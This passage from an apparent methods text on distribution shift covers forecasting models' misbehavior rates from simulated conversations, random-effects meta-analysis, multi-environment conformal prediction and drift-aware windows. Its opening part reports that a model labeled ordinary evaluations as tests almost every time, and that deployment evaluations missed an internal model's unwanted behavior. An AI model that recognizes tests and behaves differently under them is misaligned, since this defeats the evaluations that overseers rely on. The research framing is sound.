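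To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 continue its own production conversations in the simulated setting, which removed any difference in what users asked. The largest errors remained, so they must have come from differences between the simulated setting and the real system. Without those differences, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Much of this shift was therefore a fixable engineering fault, and Williams and colleagues report that they have since corrected the main suspected cause.

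A much simpler forecast, which assumed that each kind of misbehavior would stay at the previous model's rate, did about as well as the simulation. It was more accurate for 9 of the 20 kinds, and the simulation was no better overall by the researchers' chosen score. But the simulation was more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

Realistic conversations also made the tests harder to recognize. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labeled at least 98.9% of those from each group of ordinary evaluations as tests, compared with 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones.

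Outside researchers do not have access to recent private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the exercise with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. On average, the predicted rates were within a factor of about three of the production rates. If a misbehavior occurs 100 times in 100,000 replies, the margin of sampling error is only about 20%, so a threefold error is many times larger. If it occurs only once or twice, chance alone can produce a threefold error. The predictions were much worse for misbehavior connected with using tools and carrying out long tasks, which few people asked chatbots to do in 2023.

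### Which cases get checked

Someone had a reason to check each of these estimates, often because something looked wrong. The CDC had already noticed that the Household Pulse results differed from the CDC's own count. Recht and colleagues chose two test sets that had been reused for so long that people suspected the scores were too high. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* quotes OpenAI's account of an internal model with unwanted behavior that deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI would have had no such problem to report if the model had behaved as expected.

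The German vaccine surveys, the election polls and the GPT-5.4 forecasts are less open to this objection, because the researchers chose which cases to include without regard to how large the errors were. The 95% margins contained the true value for 15% to 26% of the German surveys, 73% to 88% of the polls and about half of the forecasts. Only the presidential polls came fairly close to 95%.

These collections are selective in other ways. Von Glasenapp could include only surveys whose owners shared their data. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues left out elections to the House of Representatives because pollsters cover only a few unusual House races. Williams and colleagues studied one company's chat product and excluded business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not agreed to the use of their data. They made the same exclusions in the forecasts and the production results,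 so their comparison leaves out any difference between the included and excluded conversations.

All three cases also concern rates that someone was going to measure anyway. A clinic that adopts a new treatment and gets the success rate it expected has little reason to publish that result. Nobody knows how often shift is negligible in decisions like the one in the running example, and an analyst who uses a figure from these cases may set the shift budget too high.

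## How can the size of a shift be estimated from several environments?

When an analyst's log covers several clinics, differences in the new option's success rate between them are evidence of how far the next clinic may differ. The analyst can use those differences to set a shift budget instead of borrowing one from vaccine surveys or election polls. Statisticians who combine the results of medical trials face the same problem. They usually use a random-effects model, which separates real differences between environments from sampling noise.

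### Measuring the spread between sites

In a random-effects model, each environment has its own true value, and these values follow a distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ, the between-environment spread. The analyst observes each true value with some sampling error. If the sampling errors are independent of the true values, the variances add:

variance of the observed rates = τ² + sampling variance of one rate.

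The observed rates are therefore more spread out than the true ones. For this reason, Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009) warn in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* against predicting future effects from a histogram of observed results. To estimate τ², the analyst subtracts the sampling variance from the variance of the observed rates.

Suppose the running example's log comes from eight sites with 1,000 trials each. The new option's success rates at the sites average 62% and have a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. One site's rate has a sampling variance of 0.62 × 0.38/1,000 = 0.000236, so

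τ² = 0.035² − 0.000236 = 0.00099,

and τ is about 3.1 points.

When sites have different numbers of trials, the analyst weights each site by wᵢ, which is 1 divided by its sampling variance, and adds up the weighted squared deviations from the weighted average. Call the total Q and the number of environments K. If τ were zero, Q would average K − 1, so the usual estimate is based on the excess:

τ² = (Q − (K − 1)) / (Σwᵢ − Σwᵢ²/Σwᵢ).

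The analyst replaces a negative result with zero. For sites of equal size, the formula reduces to the subtraction above.

The estimate of τ includes every lasting difference between sites, including differences in record-keeping. If one clinic counts partial recoveries as successes and the others do not, the estimate goes up even if patients respond the same way everywhere. Higgins and colleagues note that real diversity and bias are often hard to separate. An error that all the sites share does not affect the estimate, just as an error common to all the reward models in an ensemble does not affect their disagreement.

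### A bound for a new site

The right margin depends on where people will use the new option.

| Where the new option will be used | Margin (points) | Lower 95% bound | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same eight sites, in the same proportions | 0.9 | 61.1% | New option |
| All sites of this kind, on average | 2.3 | 59.7% | Known option |
| One new site | 6.4 | 55.6% | Known option |

For the same eight sites, the analyst can pool the 8,000 trials and use the ordinary margin. For the average over all sites, the eight site rates are the data, and their mean has a standard error (SE) of 3.5/√8 = 1.24 points. A new site also has its own deviation from that average, so the lower prediction bound is

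mean − t × √(τ² + SE²) = 0.62 − 1.895 × √(0.00099 + 0.00015) = 0.556.

Here t is the 95% quantile of the t-distribution with K − 1 = 7 degrees of freedom. It replaces the normal value of 1.645 because the analyst has estimated the spread from only eight sites.

Higgins and colleagues use K − 2 degrees of freedom, which gives a t of 1.943 and a bound of 55.4%. *When should meta-analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* calls this an ad hoc modification, and *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* uses K − 1. If the true rates followed a normal distribution and sampling noise were negligible, K − 1 would be exactly right. The choice hardly matters with eight sites, but with three, t is 2.9 using K − 1 and 6.3 using K − 2.

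Caution about a single new site is justified. If the mean is 62%, τ is 3.1 points and the true rates are normally distributed, the new option does worse than 60% at about a quarter of all sites. Even if the analyst knew μ and τ exactly, the lower bound for one new site would exceed 60% only if τ were below about 1.2 points. But rejecting the new option everywhere would forgo an average gain of two points. The analyst must therefore decide whether the rule should protect each site or the average over sites.

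In *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed seven trials of a 10 mg dose of the antidepressant vortioxetine. Compared with placebo, the drug lowered scores on a 60-point depression scale by an average of 3.6 points (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 5.0). The widest prediction interval for the effect in a new population ran from a reduction of 8.1 points to an increase of 0.9. The drug clearly works on average, but these trials cannot rule out that it has no effect, or does slight harm, in some similar population.

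### The sample size that counts

The number of environments matters much more than the number of trials. In the running example, the bound for the average over all sites is 59.7%. If each of the eight sites had a million trials instead of 1,000 and the true spread were the same, the bound would rise only to 59.9%. But if the original 8,000 trials came from 80 sites with 100 trials each, the bound would be 60.9%, and the rule would adopt the new option for general use.

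It also determines how well the analyst can estimate τ. The table assumes normally distributed true values and no sampling noise within environments, so real estimates are less precise. The table's third column gives the one-sided 95% margin for a new environment.

| Environments | 95% interval for the true spread, as a multiple of the estimate | Margin, as a multiple of the estimated spread | Chance that a new environment is worse than all those seen |
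|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 to 6.3 | 3.4 | 25% |
| 8 | 0.7 to 2.0 | 2.0 | 11% |
| 20 | 0.8 to 1.5 | 1.8 | 4.8% |
| 50 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.0% |

With three environments, an estimated spread of three points is consistent with a true spread anywhere from about 1.6 to 19 points.

Sampling noise can also make the estimate zero when the true spread is not. If eight sites have 1,000 trials each and the true spread is one point, the subtraction gives zero or less about a third of the time. An analyst who accepts the zero makes no allowance for shift. A moderate number of studies can still leave the spread very uncertain. Higgins and colleagues combined 14 studies that compared people with eating disorders and healthy people on a test of switching between tasks. Their Bayesian analysis gave a 95% interval for τ from 0.005 to 0.44 on a standardized scale, a range of about ninetyfold.

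Mátrai and colleagues simulated how these errors affect prediction intervals. With seven studies and substantial variation between them, most methods produced nominal 95% intervals that covered only 80–90% of true effects on average. The parametric bootstrap, a computationally intensive method, averaged about 94%. But half of its intervals covered about 99% or more, so that average combined many intervals that were too wide with a few that were much too narrow. An analyst with a single log cannot tell whether their interval is too wide or too narrow. In simulations with little variation between studies, zero estimates of τ produced a cluster of intervals that covered only about 40% of true effects, even with 30 studies.

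### Using ranks instead of a normal distribution

The t-based bound assumes that the true rates are normally distributed across sites, which is hard to check with eight sites. An analyst can avoid this assumption by using only the rank order of the sites.

Suppose the K logged environments and the new one are exchangeable. Each of the K + 1 is then equally likely to be the worst, so the chance that the new one is worse than all those seen is

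1/(K + 1).

With eight sites this is 1/9, so the lowest logged rate is an 89% lower bound for a new site with the same number of trials. For a 95% bound, 1/(K + 1) must be at most 0.05, which requires at least 19 environments. A two-sided interval from the lowest rate to the highest doubles the chance of a miss, so it requires at least 39. With fewer environments, any claim of 95% confidence depends on an assumption about the shape of the distribution, even if τ is known. Higgins and colleagues point out that, without such an assumption, a general inequality guarantees 95% coverage only for an interval extending 4.47 standard deviations on either side of the mean, which is 14 points either way in the running example.

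*Analytic methodology for demographic variation analyses* applies the ranking idea to a survey of 22 countries. It uses the lowest and highest country values as an interval for another country and states the coverage as (K − 1)/(K + 1), or 91%, instead of stretching the interval to reach 95%. Before taking the extremes, it removes the extra spread due to sampling noise by pulling each country's estimate toward the mean by a factor of

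√(τ²/(τ² + sampling variance)).

In the running example the factor is 0.90, so a site with an observed rate of 56% would count as 56.6%.

### Prediction intervals for a whole environment

The same ranking argument can protect predictions about individual cases. Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios*, extend conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn a model's past errors into prediction intervals by ranking them. Ordinary conformal prediction ranks the errors on individual cases and requires all cases to be exchangeable. Duchi and colleagues rank whole environments as well. Their multi-environment split conformal method works as follows, where β is the share of cases that the intervals may miss within an environment and α is the accepted chance that they miss more:

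1. Divide the environments at random into a fitting group and a calibration group.
2. Fit a prediction model to all the data from the fitting group.
3. In each calibration environment, find the error size that the model stays within for a share 1 − β of cases.
4. Arrange these error sizes from smallest to largest. If there are k of them, take the one at position (1 − α)(k + 1), rounded up.
5. For each case in the new environment, predict the outcome and add and subtract that error size.

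With 19 calibration environments, β = 0.1 and α = 0.05, the fourth step selects the largest of the 19 error sizes. With fewer than 19 environments, the required position does not exist, so the interval is unlimited.

The multi-environment jackknife makes better use of a small number of environments by using each one for both fitting and calibration. With K environments, it fits K models, each to all the environments except one, and measures each model's errors on the environment left out. It then chooses an error size by taking quantiles of these errors within and across environments, as before. For a new case, the interval runs from the lowest of the K models' predictions minus this error size to the highest plus this error size.

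Both methods guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − α, the intervals contain at least a fraction 1 − β of the outcomes in a new environment. The environments must be exchangeable, but cases within an environment may depend on one another in any way. For the split method with k calibration environments and no ties, this probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(k + 1), so with 25 calibration environments it is less than four percentage points above the target.

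Duchi and colleagues tested both methods on measurements from 15 electrodes exposed to known concentrations of dopamine, with about 20,000 readings per electrode. They trained on five electrodes chosen at random, tested on the other ten, and repeated this 100 times. Both methods reached the target coverage, and the jackknife gave narrower intervals. But five electrodes could support only weak guarantees, despite their 100,000 readings. With β at 5% and a high confidence requirement, the intervals became very wide. In experiments that varied β, Duchi and colleagues set α at 0.33 because a smaller α returned the whole possible range, from 0 to 2,000 nanomolar, whatever β was. Using about half of the five electrodes for calibration leaves only two or three error sizes to rank, so α must be at least a third or a quarter, respectively.

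In a second test, the environments were 219 wildlife cameras, which differ in lighting, background and the animals they photograph. A model had to identify the species in each picture. With 50 cameras for training and 169 for testing, the split method gave smaller sets of possible species than the jackknife. When there are many environments, the jackknife gives larger sets because it takes the lowest and highest of many models' predictions, while the split method still has enough environments to train on after setting some aside for calibration.

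One unusual environment can make the intervals too wide everywhere, because a small α selects the largest error sizes. Duchi and colleagues reduce this problem with a few labeled cases from the new environment. They divide the errors in each environment by a measure of how large its errors tend to be, rank the results, and multiply the chosen value by the new environment's measure. With 30 labeled readings per electrode or 20 labeled pictures per camera, the intervals or sets became smaller on average without losing the guarantee.

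Even so, the guarantee averages over the environments that might come next. Duchi and colleagues show that a useful guarantee for one particular environment is essentially impossible without further assumptions. A manager who knows that the next site is a particular rural clinic cannot assume that the intervals have a 95% chance of working there.

### Choosing a radius by holding out cities

Distributionally robust optimization requires a radius for an ambiguity set instead of a margin for one number. Blanchet, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits*, estimated this radius from differences between cities. They used data on 180,002 voters in 101 cities from an experiment before Michigan's August 2006 primary election. The experimenters randomly sent each household either nothing or one of four letters urging people to vote. The strongest letter listed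 the voting records of the household and its neighbors. Blanchet and colleagues wanted a policy that would choose the best action for each voter in a city outside the training data. They scored each outcome as 1 if the person voted and 0 otherwise, then subtracted 0.30 to 0.38, an amount close to the action's average turnout, so that the strongest letter would not automatically win.

They measured shift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcome. They estimated a shift budget, η, on this scale in three steps:

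1. Split the training cities at random, with 20% in one group and 80% in the other.
2. Estimate the divergence between the groups as the sum of a part for voters' characteristics, which is covariate shift, and a part for turnout given those characteristics, which is conditional shift.
3. Repeat this for 100 random splits and look at the distribution of the results.

About 90% of the estimates were below 0.2. Blanchet and colleagues treat this figure as a guide and describe the final choice as more managerial than scientific.

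They then held out each of the 101 cities in turn and trained on the rest. The ordinary policy averaged 0.039 across the held-out cities, and the robust policies had similar averages but did better in bad cases. In the worst 5% of cities, the ordinary policy scored −0.110 or lower, and the robust policy with η = 0.2 scored −0.079 or lower. With η = 0.4, the policy became so cautious that it sent almost nobody a letter.

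Part of this improvement may come from how Blanchet and colleagues scored the policies. In each held-out city, they used only the voters who had happened to receive the action that the policy would choose. Ten in 18 voters received nothing, but only two in 18 received each letter. In an average city of about 1,800 voters, the standard error of the score is about 1.5 points for a policy that sends nothing and more than three points for a policy that sends everyone the same letter. A policy that sends fewer letters will therefore have fewer very low scores even if it is no more robust.

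The splits also measure a different shift from the one in the test. Averaging over 20 cities cancels much of what makes each city unusual. If the cities are the same size and a quantity varies between them with standard deviation τ, the difference between the averages of 20 and 80 cities has a standard deviation of

τ√(1/20 + 1/80) = τ/4.

A single new city differs from the average of the other 100 by about τ. For small shifts, the KL divergence grows with the square of the difference, so the random splits would underestimate the divergence for a single city by a factor of about 16. Holding out one city at a time when estimating η would avoid this, but each estimate would be noisier because of the smaller samples.

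A radius on this scale can also be far larger than a decision about one success rate requires. A KL budget of 0.2 would let the new option's rate in the running example fall from 62% to 31%. A 3.1-point drop, equal to the spread between sites, requires a budget of about 0.002. The divergence between groups of cities includes every difference in voters' ages, household sizes and past voting, whether or not it affects the decision.

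### Why estimated distances are too large

The estimated distance between two samples is almost always positive, even when both come from the same distribution, because the samples almost never match exactly and a distance cannot be negative. For example, if two sites both have a true success rate of 62% and run 1,000 trials each, their observed rates differ by 1.7 percentage points on average.

The error is worse when an analyst compares whole distributions. For two samples of sizes n₁ and n₂ from the same distribution over c categories, the estimated KL divergence averages about

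((c − 1)/2) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

when each category has enough records. Suppose voters' characteristics formed 1,000 equally common combinations. Sampling noise alone would produce an estimate of about 0.02 for an 80/20 split of the Michigan data. For a single city of 1,800 voters against the rest, there are too few records per combination for the formula to be accurate, but the noise would come to about 0.3, more than the 0.2 that Blanchet and colleagues found for groups of cities. The Wasserstein distance has the same problem in many dimensions, because its sampling error shrinks so slowly.

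If the analyst only needs the difference between two success rates, there is an exact correction on the squared scale:

estimated squared shift = (difference in observed rates)² − sampling variance of site 1 − sampling variance of site 2.

This is right on average, although a single result can be negative. The analyst should average over pairs of sites first and replace the average with zero if it is negative, because replacing each negative result separately would bring back the upward bias. For sites of equal size, half the average over all pairs is the τ² of the random-effects model.

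For other distances, an analyst can measure the noise by pooling the records from two sites, dividing them at random into groups of the original sizes, and computing the distance between the groups. Repeating this many times shows which distances arise without any shift. If some records within a site are related, such as several visits by one patient, the analyst must keep them together when dividing the pool.

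Subtracting the average shuffled distance from the observed one can overcorrect. If two sites with 1,000 trials each have true rates three points apart, their observed rates differ by about 3.2 points on average. Subtracting the 1.7 points expected from noise leaves about 1.4 points, less than half the true shift. The squared correction gives the right answer on average because noise adds its variance to the expected squared distance.

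### Allowing more change in some directions

A single radius allows every feature to change by the same amount, but environments usually differ more in some respects than in others. In the running example, the new option succeeds on 70% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones, and 60% of cases are easy. Suppose that across the logged sites, the share of easy cases differs from its average by up to 15 percentage points, while the success rate on each kind of case differs from its average by at most one percentage point.

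A set that allows all three numbers to fall by 15 points has a worst case of 0.45 × 55% + 0.55 × 35% = 44%. A set that follows the observed pattern has a worst case of 0.45 × 69% + 0.55 × 49% = 58%. Both sets include the observed change in the mix of cases, but the first also includes large drops in success that have not been observed at any site.

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Stable Adversarial Learning under Distributional Shifts*, learn such a set from data. They start with a Wasserstein ball and give each feature a weight of at least 1. A higher weight makes changes in that feature count more toward the distance, so the set allows less change in it. Training alternates between fitting the model to the worst case in the current set and adjusting the weights to reduce the model's average loss over the training environments plus a multiple of the largest gap in loss between any two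 of them. In a task such as telling waterbirds from landbirds in photographs, features of the bird should receive high weights and features of the background should keep weights near 1, because the link between background and species changes from place to place.

Liu and colleagues prove that the weighted set lies inside the uniform set of the same radius but extends the full radius along features with a weight of 1. The decision can therefore be less cautious without losing protection against changes in the features that have varied. This advantage depends on their assumption that the stable features predict the outcome the same way in every environment, including new ones. If one of those features later becomes unreliable, the narrower set protects less than the uniform one. With only a few training environments, a feature can also look stable by chance.

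### When the next environment is unlike the others

All these methods learn from the environments in the log, and their guarantees require the next environment to be exchangeable with those or to lie in a set based on them. Higgins and colleagues describe exchangeability as a judgment that effects may differ but nobody can say in advance which will be larger. That judgment is often wrong, because people tend to try a new option first where they expect it to work.

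Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, studied a program tested at enough sites to measure the problem. The company Opower mails households reports that compare their energy use with their neighbors' and suggest ways to save. By February 2013, utilities had tested the reports in 111 randomized trials with 8.6 million households. Allcott used detailed data on about 508,000 households at the first ten sites to predict the average effect at the next 101.

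The reports cut electricity use by about 1.67% at the first ten sites but by only 1.26% at the later ones. Adjusting for differences between the households did not narrow this gap, and the adjusted predictions were 0.41 or 0.66 percentage points too high, depending on the method. Across the later sites, the predicted and actual effects were uncorrelated.

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the average effect at the first ten sites and the average at later sites. Across all 111 sites, the estimated effects had a standard deviation of 0.45 points and an average standard error of 0.18, which implies a τ of about 0.41. If the first ten sites had been a random sample, their average would typically have differed from the later average by about 0.15 points. The actual difference was nearly three times that.

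Allowing for τ would have helped, but not enough. If an analyst had estimated τ correctly and computed a lower 95% prediction bound from the first ten sites, the bound would have been about 0.87%. If the later sites' true effects were normally distributed around 1.26%, about 17% of them would have fallen below the bound, instead of 5%.

Allcott found several reasons for the decline. Utilities in environmentalist areas were more likely to adopt the program, and their customers responded more strongly. Utilities often began with heavy energy users, who had more to save, and later expanded to other customers. Investor-owned utilities tended to join later and saw smaller effects. Each choice was reasonable for those who made it, but together they made effects at the early sites a poor predictor of effects at the later ones.

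Medical trials can have the same problem. Allcott describes two large trials of carotid endarterectomy, an operation on a neck artery, which admitted only experienced hospitals and surgeons with low death rates. After the trials found the operation relatively effective, its use nearly doubled. A study of administrative records then showed significantly higher death rates at hospitals outside the trials. A τ estimated from the trial hospitals would have reflected only the variation among experienced hospitals.

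An analyst who can still choose the sites can list all the places where people might use the option and select some at random. If every selected site takes part, this removes site-selection bias for that list, because selection no longer depends on how well the option works. A small random sample can still be unrepresentative in some respects, and deliberate choice can do better. *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity* (Gechter, Hirano and colleagues, 2024) used data from South Asia to compare ways of choosing sites. Basing policy on randomly selected sites, or on the sites with the largest expected effects, was much less efficient than using sites chosen by the paper's statistical model. But the benefit of deliberate choice depends on the model used to choose. *AExGym* (2024) tested a standard optimal-design method that chose sites by their features to predict whether the effect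 would be positive or negative elsewhere, and it did worse than random selection.

A planner who suspects a shift in a particular direction, such as toward poorer schools, can also choose the experimental sites that minimize the worst error over shifts in that direction (Bouyamourn, 2025, *Experimental Site Selection Under Directional Distribution Shifts*). The method assumes that treatment effects change only gradually with a site's characteristics. In simulations based on a school experiment in Tennessee and a microcredit experiment in Morocco, it had less bias and lower average squared error than existing methods when the shift followed the specified direction.

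If the log already exists, the analyst can hold out whole kinds of site instead of single sites, for example by using only city clinics to predict results at rural ones. When sites joined over time, as Opower's did, the analyst can use the early ones to predict the later ones. An error well above what τ implies is evidence that the sites are not exchangeable, and the analyst should then base the shift budget on that error.

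## How can the size of a shift be estimated from changes over time?

When a log comes from a single clinic, the analyst can treat each year as an environment and measure how much the new option's success rate has changed between years. The methods for comparing sites do not carry over directly, because neighboring years usually resemble each other more than distant ones, and the target lies beyond the last year in the log. If a rate has fallen steadily from 69% to 55% over eight years, its average is 62%, but the best guess for next year is 53%.

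Years are therefore rarely exchangeable, and the probability that a new year is worse than all K earlier ones can be well above 1/(K + 1). If the true rate declines steadily, the new year is certain to be the worst. If the rate instead moves by independent random steps, equally likely to go up or down, the chance of a new low is about 20% after eight years and about 13% after 19, compared with 11% and 5% for exchangeable years.

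### Testing forecasts on past dates

A rolling back-test measures how wrong the analyst's estimates would have been in the past:

1. Pick a past date and set aside everything the analyst could not have known then.
2. Estimate the success rate from the remaining data, in the same way as for the current decision.
3. Compare the estimate with the rate observed after the intended delay, called the horizon.
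4. Repeat this from later dates.
5. Average the squared errors and subtract the part that sampling noise explains.

Suppose the running example's log covers nine years with 1,000 trials each, and the analyst uses each year's rate to forecast the next. The eight forecast errors have a typical (root-mean-square) size of 3.0 percentage points. Subtracting the sampling variance of both years' rates, as for two sites, gives a typical yearly change in the true rate of

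√(0.030² − 2 × 0.000236) = 0.021,

or 2.1 points. If most of the errors have the same sign, the rate has a trend, and the analyst should correct the forecast for it as well as allowing for the remaining error.

The first step is easy to get wrong when outcomes take time to arrive. A lender who scores new loans in January 2016 does not yet know whether most borrowers from 2015 will repay. A back-test that trains on those borrowers' final outcomes will look better than any forecast the lender could have made at the time.

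The number of separate test periods limits a back-test much more than the number of records. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, evaluated credit-risk models on 1.35 million loans from 2007 to 2018 but had only nine yearly test periods. They compared rules for deciding when to retrain a model, and because there were so few periods, their 69 combinations of thresholds produced only 23 different sequences of actions. They also derived the thresholds from the same nine periods they used to compare the rules, so the best rule's results are probably somewhat optimistic.

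Starting a new forecast every month adds less information than the same number of independent forecasts would, because neighboring forecasts share most of their months. Nine years of monthly data contain 85 pairs of consecutive 12-month periods but cover only eight year-to-year changes. Shorter horizons give more independent errors, but the analyst then has to extrapolate to a full year. A typical monthly change of half a point adds up to six points in a year if every change goes the same way, and to about 1.7 points if the changes are independent.

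Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, ran into this limit in a test on daily returns of stocks and funds from 2007 to 2025. Each month, the method calibrated the radius on 12 past blocks of data, but a 95% guarantee based on ranks needs at least 19. The correct radius was therefore infinite, and Guo reports the affected methods as inactive.

### How far back to look

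A back-test measures the error of a given estimate, but the analyst must also decide how much old data to include. A longer window reduces sampling noise but brings in data from conditions that have since changed.

Suppose the success rate falls by d per trial and the analyst averages the last w trials. The sampling margin is c/√w, where c = 1.645 × 0.5 = 0.82. The average trial in the window is w/2 trials old, so the estimate is too high by about dw/2. The total allowance for the current rate is

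c/√w + dw/2.

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives w^(3/2) = c/d, so the best window is

w = (c/d)^(2/3).

If the rate falls by one percentage point per 1,000 trials, d is 0.00001 and the best window is about 1,900 trials.

| Window (trials) | Sampling margin (points) | Bias from drift (points) | Total (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.7 | 0.3 | 3.9 |
| 1,900 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
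| 5,000 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 |

Including trials older than the most recent 1,900 makes the estimate worse. An analyst who uses all 10,000 trials and sets the margin from the sample size subtracts 0.8 points from an estimate that is five points too high.

With the best window, the total is 1.5 × c^(2/3) × d^(1/3), which does not depend on how long the log is. In the running example, the rule adopts an option with an observed rate of 62% only if the total is below two points, which requires the rate to fall by less than about 0.35 points per 1,000 trials. Because of the cube root, the drift has to be eight times slower to halve the total.

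This total covers only the rate at the end of the log. If people will use the option h trials later, the allowance grows by dh, regardless of the window. If h is 3,000, the allowance grows by three points, to 5.8.

*Don't Look Back in Anger* (Keehan, Anderson and Wiesemann, 2025) extends the trade-off to whole distributions. It assumes a known limit on how far the distribution can move per period and builds a Wasserstein ball meant to contain the next period's distribution. The ball's radius includes both sampling error and drift, so it cannot shrink to zero as the history grows. Over a wide range of drift speeds, the best look-back period scales as drift^(−2/3) and the radius as drift^(1/3), the same powers as above.

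They also replace the window's sharp cutoff with weights that decrease linearly to zero as records get older. In the running example, the best such weights cover about the last 2,700 trials and reduce the total allowance from 2.8 to 2.7 points, a small gain with no drawback.

Keehan and colleagues tested their method on a simulated shop that must choose stock levels while demand drifts. Each simulation had 100 past periods, and they chose the radius and the drift limit by a rolling back-test, keeping the values that would have cost least over the last 30 periods. When demand barely changed, equal weights with no robustness did best. With ten products and faster drift, the robust weighted method cost 11% to 15% less than exponential smoothing, a standard method whose weights shrink by a constant factor with each period further back.

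Choosing the drift limit by back-test is practical, but it gives up the guarantee, which requires a limit that the analyst knows to be correct. The simulated demand also kept drifting at the same average speed after the back-test ended, so past drift may be a less reliable guide in a real shop.

### Choosing a window without knowing the drift

The formula for the best window requires the drift speed d, which analysts seldom know. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) gives an algorithm that chooses a window without estimating d. It starts with only the latest record. At each step, it compares the estimate from the last r records with the estimate from the last 2r. If the two differ by no more than four times the sampling allowance for r records, it doubles the window. Otherwise it stops and uses the last r records.

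The comparison works because doubling the window always reduces the sampling error, and it can increase the drift error by at most the difference between the true averages over the two windows. If the estimates from the two windows are close, that difference is small enough that Mazzetto and Upfal's error bound is no larger for the longer window. If they are far apart, conditions must have changed noticeably within the last 2r records.

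Mazzetto and Upfal prove that, with high probability, the final error is at most a constant multiple of the best error bound available to someone who knew the drift, apart from a very slowly growing logarithmic term. The constant can matter in practice. Suppose the sampling allowance is the ordinary margin, 0.82/√r, and the rate falls by one point per 1,000 trials. Ignoring noise, the algorithm would stop at 8,192 trials, more than four times the best window. The estimate would be 4.1 points too high, and the total allowance would be 5.0 points, compared with 2.8 at the best window. The tolerance of four sampling allowances keeps the algorithm from reacting to noise, but it also leaves a good deal of drift undetected.

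A related method in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) uses an adaptive window to estimate the difference between two models' current errors directly. This helps when a change affects both models similarly. For example, if two treatments both become less effective as patients get older, the difference between their success rates may stay stable for years, so the analyst can use a longer window to estimate the difference than to estimate either rate.

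Both methods estimate performance at the end of the log. The analyst still needs to allow for changes between then and the time of use, and can estimate the size of that allowance with a back-test over the same length of time.

### Adjusting the margin after each outcome

If outcomes keep arriving after deployment, the analyst can widen or narrow the margin according to how often recent predictions have failed. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, start from ordinary conformal prediction but replace the fixed share of misses it allows, α, with a value αₜ that changes over time. After each outcome, the update is

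αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, and γ is a step size. With a target of α = 0.1 and the step size that Gibbs and Candès used, 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045 and widens the next interval. A hit raises αₜ by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

After T outcomes, the share of misses satisfies

|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT).

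The proof first bounds αₜ. When αₜ falls below zero, the method gives an infinite interval, which cannot miss, so αₜ rises. When αₜ exceeds one, the interval is empty and must miss, so αₜ falls. Therefore αₜ always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Because αₜ equals its starting value plus γ times the sum of all the differences α − errₜ, that sum is also bounded, so the average difference must approach zero.

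The argument assumes nothing about how the data arise, so the guarantee covers drift, cycles and sudden breaks. However, it requires allowing intervals of unlimited width. *When World Models Lie* (2026) explicitly states the condition that αₜ is not clipped to a fixed range.

The bound in this guarantee shrinks slowly. With α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the right-hand side is 18 percentage points after 1,000 outcomes and 1.8 after 10,000. A larger step size tightens the bound but makes the intervals fluctuate more. The guarantee also applies only to the average, so a method that gave infinite intervals nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time would satisfy it but be useless.

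Gibbs and Candès found much better behavior than that on real data. They predicted the daily volatility of 12 stocks, and the adaptive intervals stayed close to 90% coverage for all of them. They chose four of the stocks to show in detail, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, because fixed intervals clearly failed on them. In a replay of the 2020 US presidential election, they predicted vote totals in about 3,000 counties, with eastern time zones reporting first. The fixed intervals lost coverage whenever the count moved to a new time zone, while the adaptive ones stayed near 90%.

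Coverage for the stocks was averaged over 500 trading days at a time, which can hide a short failure. Twenty misses in a row at the start of a crisis would lower that average by only about four percentage points.

The best step size depends on how fast conditions change. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) presents a method that adapts as the speed of change varies, so the speed doesn't need to be known in advance.

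### What the feedback requires

Adaptive conformal inference widens its intervals only after one has missed. If an abrupt change moves outcomes beyond anything in the past data, the method can miss 23 times in a row before αₜ drops from 0.1 to below zero. So many misses may be tolerable in daily stock forecasts, but not when a treatment is harming patients.

The method also requires each outcome before the next prediction. Gibbs and Candès leave delayed and batched outcomes as an open problem. If a treatment's result takes a year to appear, a clinic will treat a year's worth of patients before the first correction.

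The method has two further problems in the running example. An interval for a single success-or-failure outcome is of little use, so the analyst would have to predict monthly success rates instead. Ten years of data then provide only 120 outcomes. With so few, the limit on the error in coverage exceeds 100 percentage points when γ = 0.005 and is still about 16 points when γ = 0.05.

The second problem arises when the rule keeps the known option. Nobody then uses the new option, so the analyst gets no outcomes to show whether the margin was too wide. For the margin to adapt, the analyst must keep trying the new option on some cases.

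### Radii learned from a sequence

Guo tested this kind of feedback on the radius of a Wasserstein ball, using one simulated sequence of 1,500 observations with both abrupt and gradual changes. The ball was meant to contain the true distribution 95% of the time.

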